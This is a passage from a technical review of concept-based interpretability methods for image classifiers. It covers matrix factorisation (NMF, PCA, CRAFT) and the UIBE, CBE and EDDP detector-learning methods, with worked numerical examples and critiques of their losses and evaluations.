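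These methods need labelled images. Pixel-level labels are expensive, and a set made for street scenes is of little use for a classifier of X-rays. A detector trained on labels may also respond to more than the labelled concept, because it can use anything that distinguishes positive from negative examples. When Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three pictures closest to the CEO concept were of pinstripes, possibly because CEOs wear suits and ties and the CAV had partly learned to detect clothing.

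The biggest gap is whatever nobody thought to label. IBD offers a rough measure of it. The last layer of a ResNet scores each class k with a weight vector w_k, and Zhou and colleagues write this vector as a sum of concept directions q₁, …, q_n plus a remainder:

w_k = s₁q₁ + … + s_n q_n + r.

They add concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the shortest r, and allow only positive coefficients. With 660 concepts on ResNet50, the mean residual was 65.9%, which they interpret as most of the network's behaviour lying outside the labelled concepts. Some of this residual probably comes from the method, because they wanted explanations with few concepts and because, without negative coefficients, the absence of a bed cannot help explain "kitchen". The true gap is likely to be smaller than 65.9%, but the figure is large enough to justify looking for concepts without labels.

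### Factorising the embeddings

Matrix factorisation needs no concept labels. Stack N patch embeddings as the rows of a matrix V with N rows and D columns. The aim is to approximate V by a product SP, in which P has r rows, each a direction in the space of embeddings, and S holds the amount of each direction in each patch. For a single patch this means

x ≈ s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_r p_r.

Principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimise the same error under different conditions:

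- PCA: minimise ‖V − SP‖² with the rows of P perpendicular to one another and of length 1, after subtracting the mean embedding from every row of V.
- NMF: minimise ‖V − SP‖² with no negative entries in S or P.

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Without either condition, the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best approximation for a given r, by a theorem of Eckart, Young and Mirsky. PCA is the SVD of the centred data.

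*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies NMF to the patch embeddings of images from one class. To mark a concept's region, it rescales the concept's score map to run from 0 to 1 and highlights values above 0.5. It uses this rule only to illustrate concepts on images with high scores. The rule would be unreliable as a general detector because, if each image's map is rescaled separately, some patch always gets the value 1, even when the concept is absent.

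Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start from random crops of images rather than grid cells. They pass each crop through the network, average its grid into one embedding, and collect these embeddings in a matrix A. They then solve

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where U plays the role of S and the columns of W are the concept directions. For a new image, they keep W fixed and solve only for its scores. They choose the images by the class that the network predicts, not by the true class, so that its mistakes are included.

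If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT splits it. Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops that score highest for the concept and factorise their embeddings again at an earlier layer. In a test, 73 volunteers judged whether a crop fitted better with the original group or the smaller one, and picked the smaller one about 75% of the time. The 10% rule fixes the firing rate, as the quantile does in Network Dissection, so ten concepts defined this way would have a redundancy of 1 over the crops.

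Fel and colleagues write that the method of Zhang and colleagues treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This does not follow from the objective Zhang and colleagues published, which puts the embeddings from all positions into one matrix without recording where they came from.

### What orthogonality and non-negativity do

The rows of P are encoding directions, since adding more of concept i to a patch moves its embedding along pᵢ. In PCA they are also the decoding directions, because the rows are perpendicular and so projecting a centred embedding onto pᵢ returns exactly sᵢ. Using the same direction for both is correct only if the concepts themselves are perpendicular, which they often are not. Kim and colleagues report that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have CAVs that are far from perpendicular.

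In a small example of what goes wrong, half the patches show mouths and have the embedding (1, 0), and half show eyes and have the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The first direction that SVD finds is about (0.95, 0.32), halfway between the two, and both kinds of patch score 0.95 on it. The second is (0.32, −0.95), on which mouths score 0.32 and eyes −0.32. Together the two directions reproduce the embeddings exactly, but the first cannot separate mouths from eyes. A detector that fires on high scores on the second would find mouths, but no detector would find eyes, because their score is negative. PCA, which subtracts the mean first, leaves only the second direction.

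Orthogonality cannot be the whole explanation, because the natural basis is also orthogonal, yet its neurons match far more concepts than random directions do. PCA also chooses its directions by variance, and many concepts may share the direction along which embeddings vary most.

NMF drops orthogonality and only lets amounts add up, so in the same example it can use (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) themselves. Its two factor matrices have no negative entries, so their product has none either. If V contains a −2, the closest NMF can get is 0. NMF therefore suits layers that end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but not layers that end in a function with some negative outputs, such as SiLU.

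The number of factors, r, also matters. When r equals D, NMF can set P to the identity matrix and S to V. The error is then zero and the "concepts" are the neurons. Other perfect solutions may exist. For example, the embeddings (5, 3) and (6, 2) are positive weighted sums of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also of (1, 0) and (1, 1). If each neuron is the only active one on at least one patch, the neurons are the only perfect solution, apart from their order and scale. Real data is closer to this case after a ReLU, because many entries are zero. NMF therefore needs far fewer factors than there are neurons to find anything new.

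Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the resulting concepts. They showed 157 participants an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to. Each concept was illustrated with examples, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. For comparison, they also tested concepts found by k-means clustering, which assigns each patch to a single group.

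| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF's concepts were clearly more recognisable than PCA's in all three cases, but their lead over those from k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-v3. PCA's concepts were the least recognisable, although PCA preserved the network's predictions best when the researchers replaced the embeddings with each method's approximations.

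Recognisable concepts are not always useful either. Fel and colleagues measured how well people predicted a classifier's decisions after seeing explanations, relative to people who had seen none. CRAFT scored 1.53 for telling huskies from wolves and 1.15 for fossil leaves, but 0.87 for two species of fox, where the explanations do not appear to have helped.

### Good reconstruction with poor coverage

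None of these objectives includes a term for coverage or redundancy. The supervised ones score each concept separately, so the loss does not increase when patches without a label in the training list go uncovered, and two detectors with nearly the same label can learn nearly the same direction.

Reconstruction error involves every patch, but it can be small even when a factorisation misses a concept, because it weights patches by the squared length of their embeddings. Suppose 990 patches show sky, with embeddings of length 10, and 10 show a kite, with embeddings of length 3 in a perpendicular direction. The squared lengths add up to 99,000 for the sky and 90 for the kite, so a factorisation that ignores the kite can still account for 99.9% of the total. A small error doesn't rule out overlap between detectors either. NMF can use two similar directions if that improves the fit, and PCA, whose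 directions are always perpendicular, can still give one patch high scores on many of them.

Coverage and redundancy also depend on which images the method uses. Network Dissection and IBD produce one set of detectors for all of Broden. Zhang and colleagues instead ran a separate factorisation for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Fel and colleagues also used one class at a time in their examples. This is practical because images of a single class have much in common, so a handful of directions can describe them, and those directions can represent parts as specific as a dog's muzzle or a chainsaw's engine.

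Combining the sets from different classes can produce many duplicate directions. With 10 directions per class, the number Zhang and colleagues used in their human study, ImageNet would have 10,000. Grass would probably appear separately under horses, cows, sheep and many breeds of dog, and a patch of lawn could activate all of those detectors. The detectors' precision outside their own class would also be unknown, because a direction that separates grass from horse in pictures of horses might respond to any green surface elsewhere. The factorisation objective does not require images to be split by class, and CRAFT's first step allows any set of images, including a whole dataset. Factorising patches pooled from all classes might produce one shared direction for grass, but the same limited number of factors would have to cover far more concepts.

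## Detectors from clustering patches by direction, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues published Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction (UIBE), which optimises the detectors' outputs directly instead of minimising reconstruction error as matrix factorisation does. A patch shows only a few of the hundreds of concepts that a set of detectors could cover, so a good set should give a few high outputs on each patch and low outputs otherwise. UIBE therefore searches, without labels, for directions and thresholds that produce this pattern.

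### A rotation with soft clusters

The method has five steps:

1. Run unlabelled images through the classifier and collect the patch embeddings x from one layer.
2. Project each embedding onto I directions w₁, …, w_I, which all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.
3. Standardise each projection by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the result zᵢ.
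4. Compute yᵢ = σ((zᵢ − b)/M), with the same b and M for every detector.
5. Adjust the directions, b and M by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of four losses.

The value yᵢ is the patch's membership in cluster i. Unlike k-means, UIBE lets a patch belong to several clusters or to none. In all experiments I equals D, so the directions are a rotation of the neurons' axes. Because every w has length 1, M controls how sharply a detector switches from "no" to "yes". After training, undoing the standardisation gives each detector its own threshold in the original space.

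Perpendicular directions are less limiting here than in PCA because thresholds can be placed freely. In the earlier example, mouths had the embedding (1, 0) and eyes had (0.8, 0.6), and PCA found no detector for eyes. Here, a threshold of 0.9 along (1, 0) picks out mouths, and a threshold of 0.3 along the perpendicular direction (0, 1) picks out eyes.

Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that perpendicular detector directions are desirable. "Car" and "red" are independent concepts, and if their detectors pointed in similar directions, patches of cars would tend to count as red. But in the signal and distractor model, a detector has to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of other concepts, not to their detectors. These conditions are equivalent only if the encoding directions are perpendicular to each other. For concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree", an angle above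 90 degrees might be better, but 512 equally spaced directions can be at most about 90.1 degrees apart. They concede that the method does not handle concepts that occur together, such as "car" and "car door".

They also measured the angles between 660 detectors trained with labels using the IBD method. The average was 85.7 degrees on ResNet18 and 88.2 on VGG16, which they take as support for perpendicular directions. This is weak evidence, because random directions in 512 dimensions are also close to perpendicular, with an average angle of 90 degrees and a standard deviation of about 2.5. The ResNet18 detectors were on average further from perpendicular than random directions, and the closest pair was only 45.5 degrees apart.

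### Sparsity and maximum activation

The sparsity loss penalises a patch for belonging to many clusters. It divides the memberships by their sum, so that they add up to one, and takes the entropy:

L_s = average over patches of [−Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ], where qᵢ = yᵢ / Σⱼ yⱼ.

With three detectors, memberships of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) already add up to one and have an entropy of 0.57 bits. Dividing memberships of (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) by their sum gives (0.47, 0.47, 0.05), which has an entropy of 1.24 bits, so the patch in two clusters has the higher loss.

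The division also discards the overall size of the memberships. Memberships of (0.09, 0.005, 0.005) are a tenth of the first set and have the same entropy of 0.57 bits, although no detector comes close to firing. A set of detectors could therefore score well on sparsity while covering none of the dataset.

The maximum activation loss closes this loophole by using the original membership inside the logarithm:

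L_ma = average over patches of [−Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ].

The last column of the table combines the two losses using the weights from the 2023 experiments, 2 for sparsity and 5 for maximum activation.

| Memberships | Sparsity loss | Maximum activation loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 3.98 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.32 | 4.08 |
| 0.09, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.57 | 3.89 | 20.59 |

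The uncovered patch now costs about five times as much as the others. Surprisingly, the maximum activation loss is lower for the patch in two clusters than for the patch in one. The reason becomes clear if we write Y for the sum of a patch's memberships. Since yᵢ = qᵢY, the loss for one patch is

−Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ = (entropy of q) − log₂ Y,

which rewards a larger total membership. If k detectors fire with outputs near 1 and the rest are near 0, the entropy and log₂ Y are both log₂ k and cancel out. The maximum activation loss is then zero however many detectors fire, so only the sparsity loss holds redundancy down. With the weights above, such a patch costs 2 log₂ k in total, or nothing for one detector, 2 for two and 4 for four.

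The sparsity loss penalizes redundancy directly, because it grows with the number of detectors that respond to a patch. Neither loss counts covered patches, but the maximum activation loss encourages coverage indirectly. If a patch is uncovered, every yᵢ is below 0.5, so every −log₂ yᵢ is above 1 and the patch adds more than 1 bit to this loss. The share of uncovered patches therefore cannot exceed the average loss per patch in bits. An average of 0.2 bits, for example, guarantees coverage of at least 80%.

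Both losses use memberships rather than firings, so they can be high even when coverage and redundancy look ideal. Suppose one of 512 detectors has an output of 0.9 on a patch and the other 511 have outputs of 0.01. Only one detector fires, but the small outputs add up to 5.11 and the entropy is 8.3 bits, close to the maximum of 9. For a low loss, nearly all the detectors must have outputs well below 0.01.

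### The margin and the inactive detectors

Shrinking M is an easy way to make every output confident, because dividing by a tiny number pushes the sigmoid towards 0 or 1 whatever the direction. The maximum margin loss, L_mm = 1/M, penalises this. For y to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, z has to rise by about 4.4M. That is 4.4 standard deviations when M is 1 and the loss is 1, but only 0.44 when M is 0.1 and the loss is 10. With a wide transition, outputs can be confident only if few patches lie near the threshold, so the losses together favour directions that leave a gap between the patches that activate the detector and those that don't.

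One problem remains. If a single detector fired on almost every patch and the others never fired, sparsity and maximum activation would both be nearly perfect. UIBE's fourth loss, the inactive classifier loss, penalises detectors that respond to too few patches. The 2023 version divided the detectors into groups with different minimum shares. The number of groups turned out to make little difference, and Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (2024), replaced them with a single minimum ν = τ/I:

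L_ic = average over detectors of [(1/ν) · max(0, ν − average over patches of yᵢ^γ)].

The loss is 0 when every detector reaches the minimum and 1 when none responds. With τ = 0.9 and 512 detectors, ν is about 0.18% of the patches. The exponent γ, which was 2.5 in the 2023 experiments, stops detectors from reaching the minimum by responding weakly to many patches. Without it, a detector that outputs 0.02 on every patch would reach the minimum without ever firing, because its average output is more than ten times ν. With γ = 2.5, each of those outputs counts as only about 0.00006, far below ν.

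Redundancy is the sum of the detectors' firing rates, so the inactive classifier loss sets a rough floor for it. If every detector just reaches the minimum rate and its outputs are close to 0 or 1, redundancy is about τ. Coverage is also about τ if no two detectors fire on the same patch, but this loss doesn't prevent overlap. All 512 detectors could satisfy it by firing on the same 0.18% of patches, so the other losses have to spread them out.

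### UIBE against neurons and labels

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested UIBE on the last convolutional layer of four networks: ResNet18 and AlexNet, trained on Places365 scenes, and GoogLeNet and VGG16 with batch normalisation, trained on ImageNet. They used Broden's training images without the labels and started each run from the neurons' axes. For comparison, they computed S1 and S2 for the neurons, using Network Dissection's thresholds.

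UIBE needed the inactive classifier loss to beat the neurons' S1 on ResNet18 and VGG16. Without the loss, its S1 was well below theirs on both networks. With it, S1 was clearly higher than theirs for every value of τ tested, from 0.3 to 0.9. S2 also improved on ResNet18 but stayed level with the neurons' on VGG16. UIBE also beat the neurons on AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

The 2024 paper reports a rerun of UIBE with the simpler inactive classifier loss and tuned weights. On ResNet18, UIBE's S1 was 72% higher than the neurons' and its S2 was 55% higher. On VGG16, its S1 was 37% higher, but its S2 was 1% lower. The neurons and UIBE's detectors on ResNet18 each passed the 0.04 IoU cut-off for 201 different labels, so UIBE's higher S2 came from outlining concepts better rather than from detecting more of them.

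Some of this gain probably comes from the thresholds. Network Dissection's fixed quantile caps a neuron's IoU for large concepts, whereas UIBE's detectors can fire at different rates, so a detector for sky can cover more patches than one for lamps. Neither paper gives the neurons learned thresholds or reports average precision. Doing either would have helped separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the rotation.

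The papers also do not report coverage or redundancy, although the losses affect both. Doumanoglou and colleagues later retrained perpendicular detectors for ResNet18 with a different optimisation scheme and found coverage of 89% and redundancy of 2.25.

The 2023 comparison with supervised training used 512 UIBE detectors and 660 IBD detectors, and counted only object and part labels. UIBE had the higher S1 and the lower S2 on both ResNet18 and VGG16, and the gap in S2 was particularly wide on ResNet18.

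There is reason to doubt the researchers' explanation that a concept may need several directions. On VGG16, even the neurons, which were not trained to detect concepts, had a higher S1 than IBD. IBD must produce a detector for every label on its list, including rare and difficult ones, whereas an unsupervised detector gets whichever label fits it best. S1 also depends on the thresholds, which IBD's resampling shifts. The comparison does show that the unsupervised detectors outlined their assigned concepts fairly well.

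### Removing detected concepts to make the classifier unsure

UIBE does not use the classifier's output, so a direction could divide the patches neatly even if the layers above did not use it. Concept Basis Extraction (CBE), the 2024 method, keeps UIBE's four losses and adds a fifth, the CNN classifier loss, to connect the detectors to the prediction. This loss was the first in this line of work to use the classifier's uncertainty.

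Suppose a network classifies an image as "park" because the image contains people, trees and a bench. If detectors have found these concepts, removing all of them from the embeddings should leave the network unable to identify the scene. If it still predicts "park" with confidence, the detectors have missed something it relies on.

To remove a concept, CBE moves the patch to the detector's boundary, where w·x = b. For each detector it computes the signed distance dᵢ = wᵢ·x − bᵢ, which is positive if the detector fires, and a coefficient αᵢ = σ(5dᵢ), which acts as a soft switch. The altered embedding is

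x′ = x − Σᵢ αᵢdᵢwᵢ.

If two detectors have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and thresholds of 1, a patch at (3, 0.2) has signed distances of 2 and −0.8 from the detectors' boundaries. The first detector fires, so α₁ is almost exactly 1 and the patch moves 2 units back along (1, 0). The second does not fire, so α₂ is about 0.02 and the patch barely moves along (0, 1). The patch ends up at about (1, 0.21), on the boundary of the first detector and still well below the threshold of the second. Because the directions are perpendicular, moving the patch along one does not change the other detector's reading.

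CBE alters all the patches of an image in this way, runs the upper part of the network on the result X′, and computes the entropy H of the class probabilities. The loss is the negative of the average entropy:

L_cc = −average over images of H(f(X′)),

where f is the upper part of the network. Minimising it makes the prediction as unsure as possible once the detected concepts are gone. The classifier's own weights stay fixed, so only the detectors can change.

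This is another reason for CBE to cover patches that affect the prediction. A patch on which no detector fires barely changes, so its evidence still reaches the upper layers. If no detector fired on half the patches of a beach photograph, the network could well remain confident that it showed a beach.

The loss rewards any direction whose removal makes the network's prediction uncertain, whether or not the direction corresponds to a concept that people recognise. It relies on the hypothesis that recognisable concepts are often among the most influential. The change in the prediction is also hard to attribute to one concept, because CBE moves patches along the decoding direction w, and this can alter other content.

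### What CBE gained

Doumanoglou and colleagues evaluated CBE on ResNet18, VGG16 and ResNet50. The ResNet50 recognises actions in Moments in Time, a collection of short videos, and its detectors used Broden Action, which extends Broden with action labels.

| Network | Score | Neurons | UIBE | CBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | S1 | 35.52 | 60.93 | 69.43 |
| ResNet18 | S2 | 18.26 | 28.39 | 31.53 |
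| VGG16 | S1 | 34.72 | 47.58 | 48.96 |
| VGG16 | S2 | 11.86 | 11.69 | 12.11 |
| ResNet50 | S1 | 90.82 | 124.73 | 131.73 |
| ResNet50 | S2 | 16.24 | 18.47 | 26.94 |

CBE scored higher than UIBE in every comparison. Its S2 was 46% higher on ResNet50, 11% higher on ResNet18 and less than 4% higher on VGG16, where CBE scored only slightly higher than the neurons.

How the researchers chose the loss weights affects how much these results prove. For ResNet18 and VGG16, they used Broden's labels to find the weights that gave the best S2 on part of the training set. They tuned UIBE's weights first, in 100 trials, and then the new loss's weight in further trials. Training itself used no labels, but someone without labels could not have chosen the weights this way. On VGG16, the selected weight for the new loss was 0.05, the lowest value the search allowed, which suggests that the loss contributed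 little there.

The ResNet50 experiment reused the weights from ResNet18 without further tuning, so it is the best test of whether the method transfers to a new network. However, UIBE may have been a weak comparison. Of the UIBE detectors that passed the IoU cut-off on ResNet50, 665 had texture labels and 99 shared just three colour labels, which is odd for a network that recognises actions. Better weights might have improved UIBE too.

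The paper also introduces a third score, basis impurity, meant to show whether a detector responds only to its assigned concept. It compares the detectors' IoUs for all |C| concepts with an ideal table that has 1 for each detector's own label and 0 everywhere else. A perfect set scores 0, and a set with an IoU of zero for every concept scores 1/√|C|, about 0.029 for Broden's 1,197 concepts. On ResNet18, UIBE scores 0.0259 and CBE 0.0256. Both are near the bad end of the scale, mainly because the detectors' IoUs for their own labels are low, so the score adds little information beyond S1.

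The kinds of concept also changed. The figures below show how many detectors passed the cut-off in each of three categories, with the number of different labels in brackets.

| Network and category | Neurons | UIBE | CBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, objects | 116 (45) | 248 (53) | 174 (46) |
| ResNet18, scenes | 261 (121) | 117 (110) | 258 (135) |
| ResNet50, actions | 336 (86) | 140 (73) | 1,082 (120) |

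Doumanoglou and colleagues consider the increase in scene and action detectors highly plausible, since the networks learned to classify scenes and actions. On ResNet18, however, CBE has about as many scene detectors as the neurons do, so the new loss mostly reversed a drop that UIBE had caused. On ResNet50, CBE has far more scene and action detectors than the neurons do, although its 1,082 action detectors share only 120 labels.

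More scene detectors do not necessarily explain a scene classifier better. Since ResNet18's class scores are weighted sums, moving patches against the weights of the predicted class is a very direct way to make the prediction uncertain. The CNN classifier loss may therefore favor a detector for "kitchen" over detectors for the cooker and the sink. Explaining that an image is a kitchen because its patches look like a kitchen would be accurate but not very informative.

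### The objection about absent concepts

Doumanoglou and colleagues later criticised CBE for ignoring confident absences. In the two-detector example, the altered patch lies on the boundary of the first detector, but the second still clearly indicates that its concept is absent. A concept's absence can also be evidence, since a room without a bed is less likely to be a bedroom. CBE rewards the classifier for being unsure even when such evidence remains. The loss that replaced it in 2025 moves each patch towards the boundaries of all the detectors, whether they fire or not.

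The objection is logically sound, but CBE changes only the few positive readings, which probably keeps its altered patches closer to embeddings that the upper layers have learned to handle. On a typical patch, almost all of several hundred detectors are negative, and moving the patch to every boundary at once could produce an embedding unlike any from a real image.

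## Aligning the detectors' uncertainty with the classifier's, 2025 to 2026

Doumanoglou and colleagues released Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP) in September 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Like UIBE and CBE, EDDP clusters unlabelled patches by direction, but its detectors no longer have to be perpendicular, and each also has an encoding direction. The two versions, EDDP-U and EDDP-C, differ mainly in how they move a patch to make the detectors' outputs uncertain.

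### Detectors at any angle

EDDP assumes that each patch embedding is a sum of many concept signals:

x = α₁s₁ + … + α_I s_I + β₁d₁ + … + β_F d_F + c.

Here sᵢ is the encoding direction of concept i, with length 1, and αᵢ is the amount of the concept in the patch. The vectors d₁ to d_F are distractors, and c is a constant that all patches share. This extends the earlier model of one signal and one distractor to I concepts. The encoding directions can be at any angle to each other.

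The model allows at most D − I distractors. On ResNet18, where D is 512, a set of 384 detectors allows up to 128 distractors. A set of 512 allows none, so the model treats everything that varies between embeddings as a concept.

Doumanoglou and colleagues restricted UIBE to rotations of the layer's axes and standardised the projections so that all detectors could share one threshold and one margin. EDDP removes both restrictions. Each detector has its own threshold bᵢ and margin Mᵢ = 1/‖wᵢ‖, and the maximum margin loss becomes the average of 1/Mᵢ, which is the average length of the vectors wᵢ.

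The old restrictions had useful side effects, such as keeping directions from coinciding by requiring them to be perpendicular. Doumanoglou and colleagues found that without the restrictions, the directions could collapse together, or one cluster could take in almost everything, so they added two losses to prevent this.

The excessively active classifier loss sets an upper limit ρ on the share of patches to which a detector responds:

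L_eac,i = max(0, average over patches of yᵢ^γ − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

It is 0 up to the limit and 1 for a detector that responds fully to every patch. Averaging it over the detectors would hide the problem, because one runaway detector among 512 would raise the average by only 0.002. EDDP instead combines the values with a self-weighted reduction,

R(ζ₁, ζ₂, …) = Σ ζₖ^(ν+1) / Σ ζₖ^ν,

which is a weighted average in which larger values get larger weights. If one detector has a loss of 1 and the rest have 0, R is 1. It behaves much like a maximum, but gradient descent can still adjust every detector that exceeds the limit.

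For ResNet18, the researchers limited each cluster to between 400 and 50,000 patches. At 49 patches per image, that would be about 0.013% to 1.6% of the patches in all of Broden, or a larger share if the counts refer only to its training images. The lower limit ensures little coverage, since 512 clusters of 400 patches would cover at most 7% of the dataset, whereas UIBE's minimum with τ = 0.9 added up to 90%.

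The upper limit has a larger effect on the scores. A concept that occupies 10% of the patches would need at least seven detectors, and none could have a recall above about 16%. For common concepts such as sky, the method itself therefore causes some of the low recall and label sharing, however good the directions are.

The other addition, focal sparsity loss, replaces UIBE's sparsity loss. It borrows an idea from object detection, where focal loss makes training concentrate on difficult examples. Each patch gets a weight

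θ = 1 − R(q₁, …, q_I)^μ,

where the q's are its memberships divided by their sum. The loss is the average entropy of the q's, weighted by θ. With ν and μ both at 2, the earlier memberships of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) get a weight of 0.20 and those of (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) get 0.78. The plain average of their entropies is 0.91 bits, but the weighted one is 1.11, so the patch in two clusters dominates. Two detectors that collapsed onto the same direction would fire on the same patches, and this loss would rise on all of them.

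### Encoding directions from positive patches only

EDDP does not need to search for the encoding directions from scratch, because the detector's own readings provide an estimate. If zᵢ = wᵢ·x is the reading of detector i, then

ŝᵢ = cov[x, zᵢ] / var[zᵢ].

The covariance measures how each entry of the embedding varies with the reading. The formula comes from papers by Haufe, Kindermans and their colleagues, who derived it for a single concept. It gives the correct direction if the amount of the concept is independent of everything else in the embedding.

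This condition often fails when there are many concepts, because some of them exclude each other. Suppose car patches have the embeddings (4, 0) and (6, 0) and tree patches have (0, 4) and (0, 6), so that the true encoding direction for "car" is (1, 0). A car detector with w = (1, 0) outputs 4, 6, 0 and 0. Over all four patches, the formula gives (1, −0.93). Moving an embedding in that direction would add car and remove tree, so any effect on the prediction could come from either change.

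Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by using only the patches on which the detector fires. The two car patches have readings of 4 and 6, and their second entry is 0, so the estimate is (1, 0), which is correct. They assume that the amounts of different concepts are independent within the positive patches. This is more plausible than independence over the whole dataset but still far from certain. For instance, at the edge of a car, a patch with less car usually has more road, so the estimate for "car" could still include some "less road".

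They tested the estimates on 100 randomly chosen interpretable detectors from each of two networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet. They altered the pixels of images that contained a detector's concept to raise the detector's reading, and recorded the direction in which the embedding moved. About 90% of the estimated encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. Estimates made from all patches, positive and negative, matched the movement noticeably less well.

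The estimate also depends on how well w reads the concept. If the tree signal leaks into the car detector's reading, it ends up in the car's encoding direction too. In the ideal case, wᵢ is perpendicular to the encoding directions of all other concepts, which is the condition that UIBE's perpendicular detectors failed to capture. The filter-signal orthogonality loss penalises departures from it:

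L_fso = √(average over i and j of cos²(wᵢ, ŝⱼ), counting i = j as 0).

On real networks, this loss settled at about 0.02 when the researchers trained with it and was often about 0.1 when they did not. They regard 0.1 as fairly close to perpendicular. But random directions in 512 dimensions would give about 0.04, so detectors trained without the loss can line up with other concepts' signals more than they would by chance.

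A good detector should also be perpendicular to the distractors, but EDDP doesn't estimate them. Any distractor not perpendicular to w adds an error to the reading. EDDP relies on the uncertainty loss to keep the directions tied to what the classifier uses, though the formula for that loss doesn't include distractors.

### Moving a patch to where the boundaries meet

A concept can count for a class, count against it or make no difference, and an unsupervised method has no advance information about which applies. It therefore can't require a particular class score to rise or fall when a concept is added or removed. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead make the more general assumption that the classifier's prediction should be uncertain when the information about every concept is ambiguous.

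An embedding is ambiguous for one detector when it lies on that detector's boundary, where w·x = b, and for the whole set when it lies on all the boundaries at once. Uncertainty region alignment moves each patch's embedding to such a shared point and trains the detectors so that the classifier's prediction has high entropy after the move.

To derive the move, put the detector vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W, and collect the thresholds in a vector b. We want a new embedding x′ = x − dx for which every reading equals its threshold:

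Wᵀ(x − dx) = b, and therefore Wᵀdx = Wᵀx − b.

With fewer detectors than dimensions, many different moves satisfy this equation. The two versions of the method choose among them as follows:

- EDDP-U, unconstrained: dx = (Wᵀ)⁺(Wᵀx − b).
- EDDP-C, constrained: dx = Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁺(Wᵀx − b).

The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest solution when there are several, so the unconstrained version takes the shortest route to where the boundaries meet. The constrained version allows only moves that are weighted sums of encoding directions, dx = Ŝv, where the columns of Ŝ are the estimates ŝᵢ. Substituting this into the equation gives WᵀŜv = Wᵀx − b, and solving for v gives the formula.

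As in CBE, the loss is the negative of the average entropy H(f(X′)), where X′ now holds the patches moved in this way.

In the two-detector example for CBE, the move that Doumanoglou and colleagues used in 2024 left the patch at about (1, 0.21). Both versions of EDDP would aim to move it to (1, 1), where neither detector's output favors the presence or absence of its concept.

When a detector's direction differs from its encoding direction, the two versions can end up in quite different places. For example, a single detector with direction w = (0.6, 0.8), threshold b = 1 and encoding direction s = (1, 0) gives a patch at x = (3, 2) a reading of w·x = 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, which is 2.4 above the threshold.

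The unconstrained move goes along w. Since w has length 1, the patch has to move 2.4 units, and it ends up at

(3, 2) − 2.4·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 0.08).

The constrained move goes along s. One unit along s changes the reading by w·s = 0.6, so the patch has to move 2.4/0.6 = 4 units, and it ends up at

(3, 2) − 4·(1, 0) = (−1, 2).

Both points have a reading of exactly 1. The unconstrained move is shorter, but it reduces the second entry, which is unrelated to the concept, from 2 to 0.08. The constrained move keeps that entry at 2.

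However, the point (−1, 2) has a negative entry, which a layer ending in a ReLU cannot produce. Applying the ReLU gives (0, 2), where the reading is 1.6 and y is about 0.65, so the detector fires again and the patch is no longer on the boundary. Doumanoglou and colleagues introduced the constraint to avoid embeddings that the network would not use to encode concepts, but staying within the encoding directions does not guarantee this. They acknowledge the shift that the ReLU causes and correct for it when they use such points to explain individual predictions.

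The loss also enforces the alignment in only one direction. It penalises cases where the classifier is confident and the detectors are ambiguous, but not the reverse. That seems right, since a classifier could reasonably be unsure whether a picture that clearly shows both a bed and a desk is of a bedroom or an office.

### One meeting point, no meeting point and the partial move

The next three points are deductions from the formulas and training settings, not results that Doumanoglou and colleagues report.

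If there are as many independent detectors as dimensions, their boundaries meet at a single point. Suppose the example has a second detector, with w = (0, 1) and b = 0.5. Its boundary crosses the first one only at (1, 0.5), so the move sends every patch to that point, whatever the patch showed before. The two versions of the move then give the same result if the encoding directions are also independent, because Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁻¹ = (Wᵀ)⁻¹.

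Every image now turns into the same artificial image, made up of copies of one embedding, and the full move requires only that the classifier be unsure about that image. Changing the thresholds alone can achieve this. If x* is any embedding that leaves the classifier unsure when it fills the grid, setting each bᵢ to wᵢ·x* moves the meeting point to x* without changing the directions. The other losses limit how far the thresholds can shift, but the uncertainty loss by itself barely constrains the directions.

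This affects the largest of the three sets trained for each network, where I equals D. In the smaller sets, part of each embedding stays the same after the move. With 448 detectors on ResNet18, the patches can still differ in 64 dimensions, and the classifier has to be unsure whatever their values in those dimensions. The detectors' directions therefore matter in the smaller sets, because the detectors have to account for everything in the embedding that could make the prediction confident.

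When there are more detectors than dimensions, their boundaries generally have no common point. If we add a third detector to the example, with w = (1, 0) and b = 2, its boundary does not pass through (1, 0.5), and the three boundaries form a triangle. The pseudo-inverse still returns a point, the one that minimises the sum of the squared differences between readings and thresholds. Here it is (1.82, 0.26), where the three outputs are about 0.57, 0.44 and 0.46.

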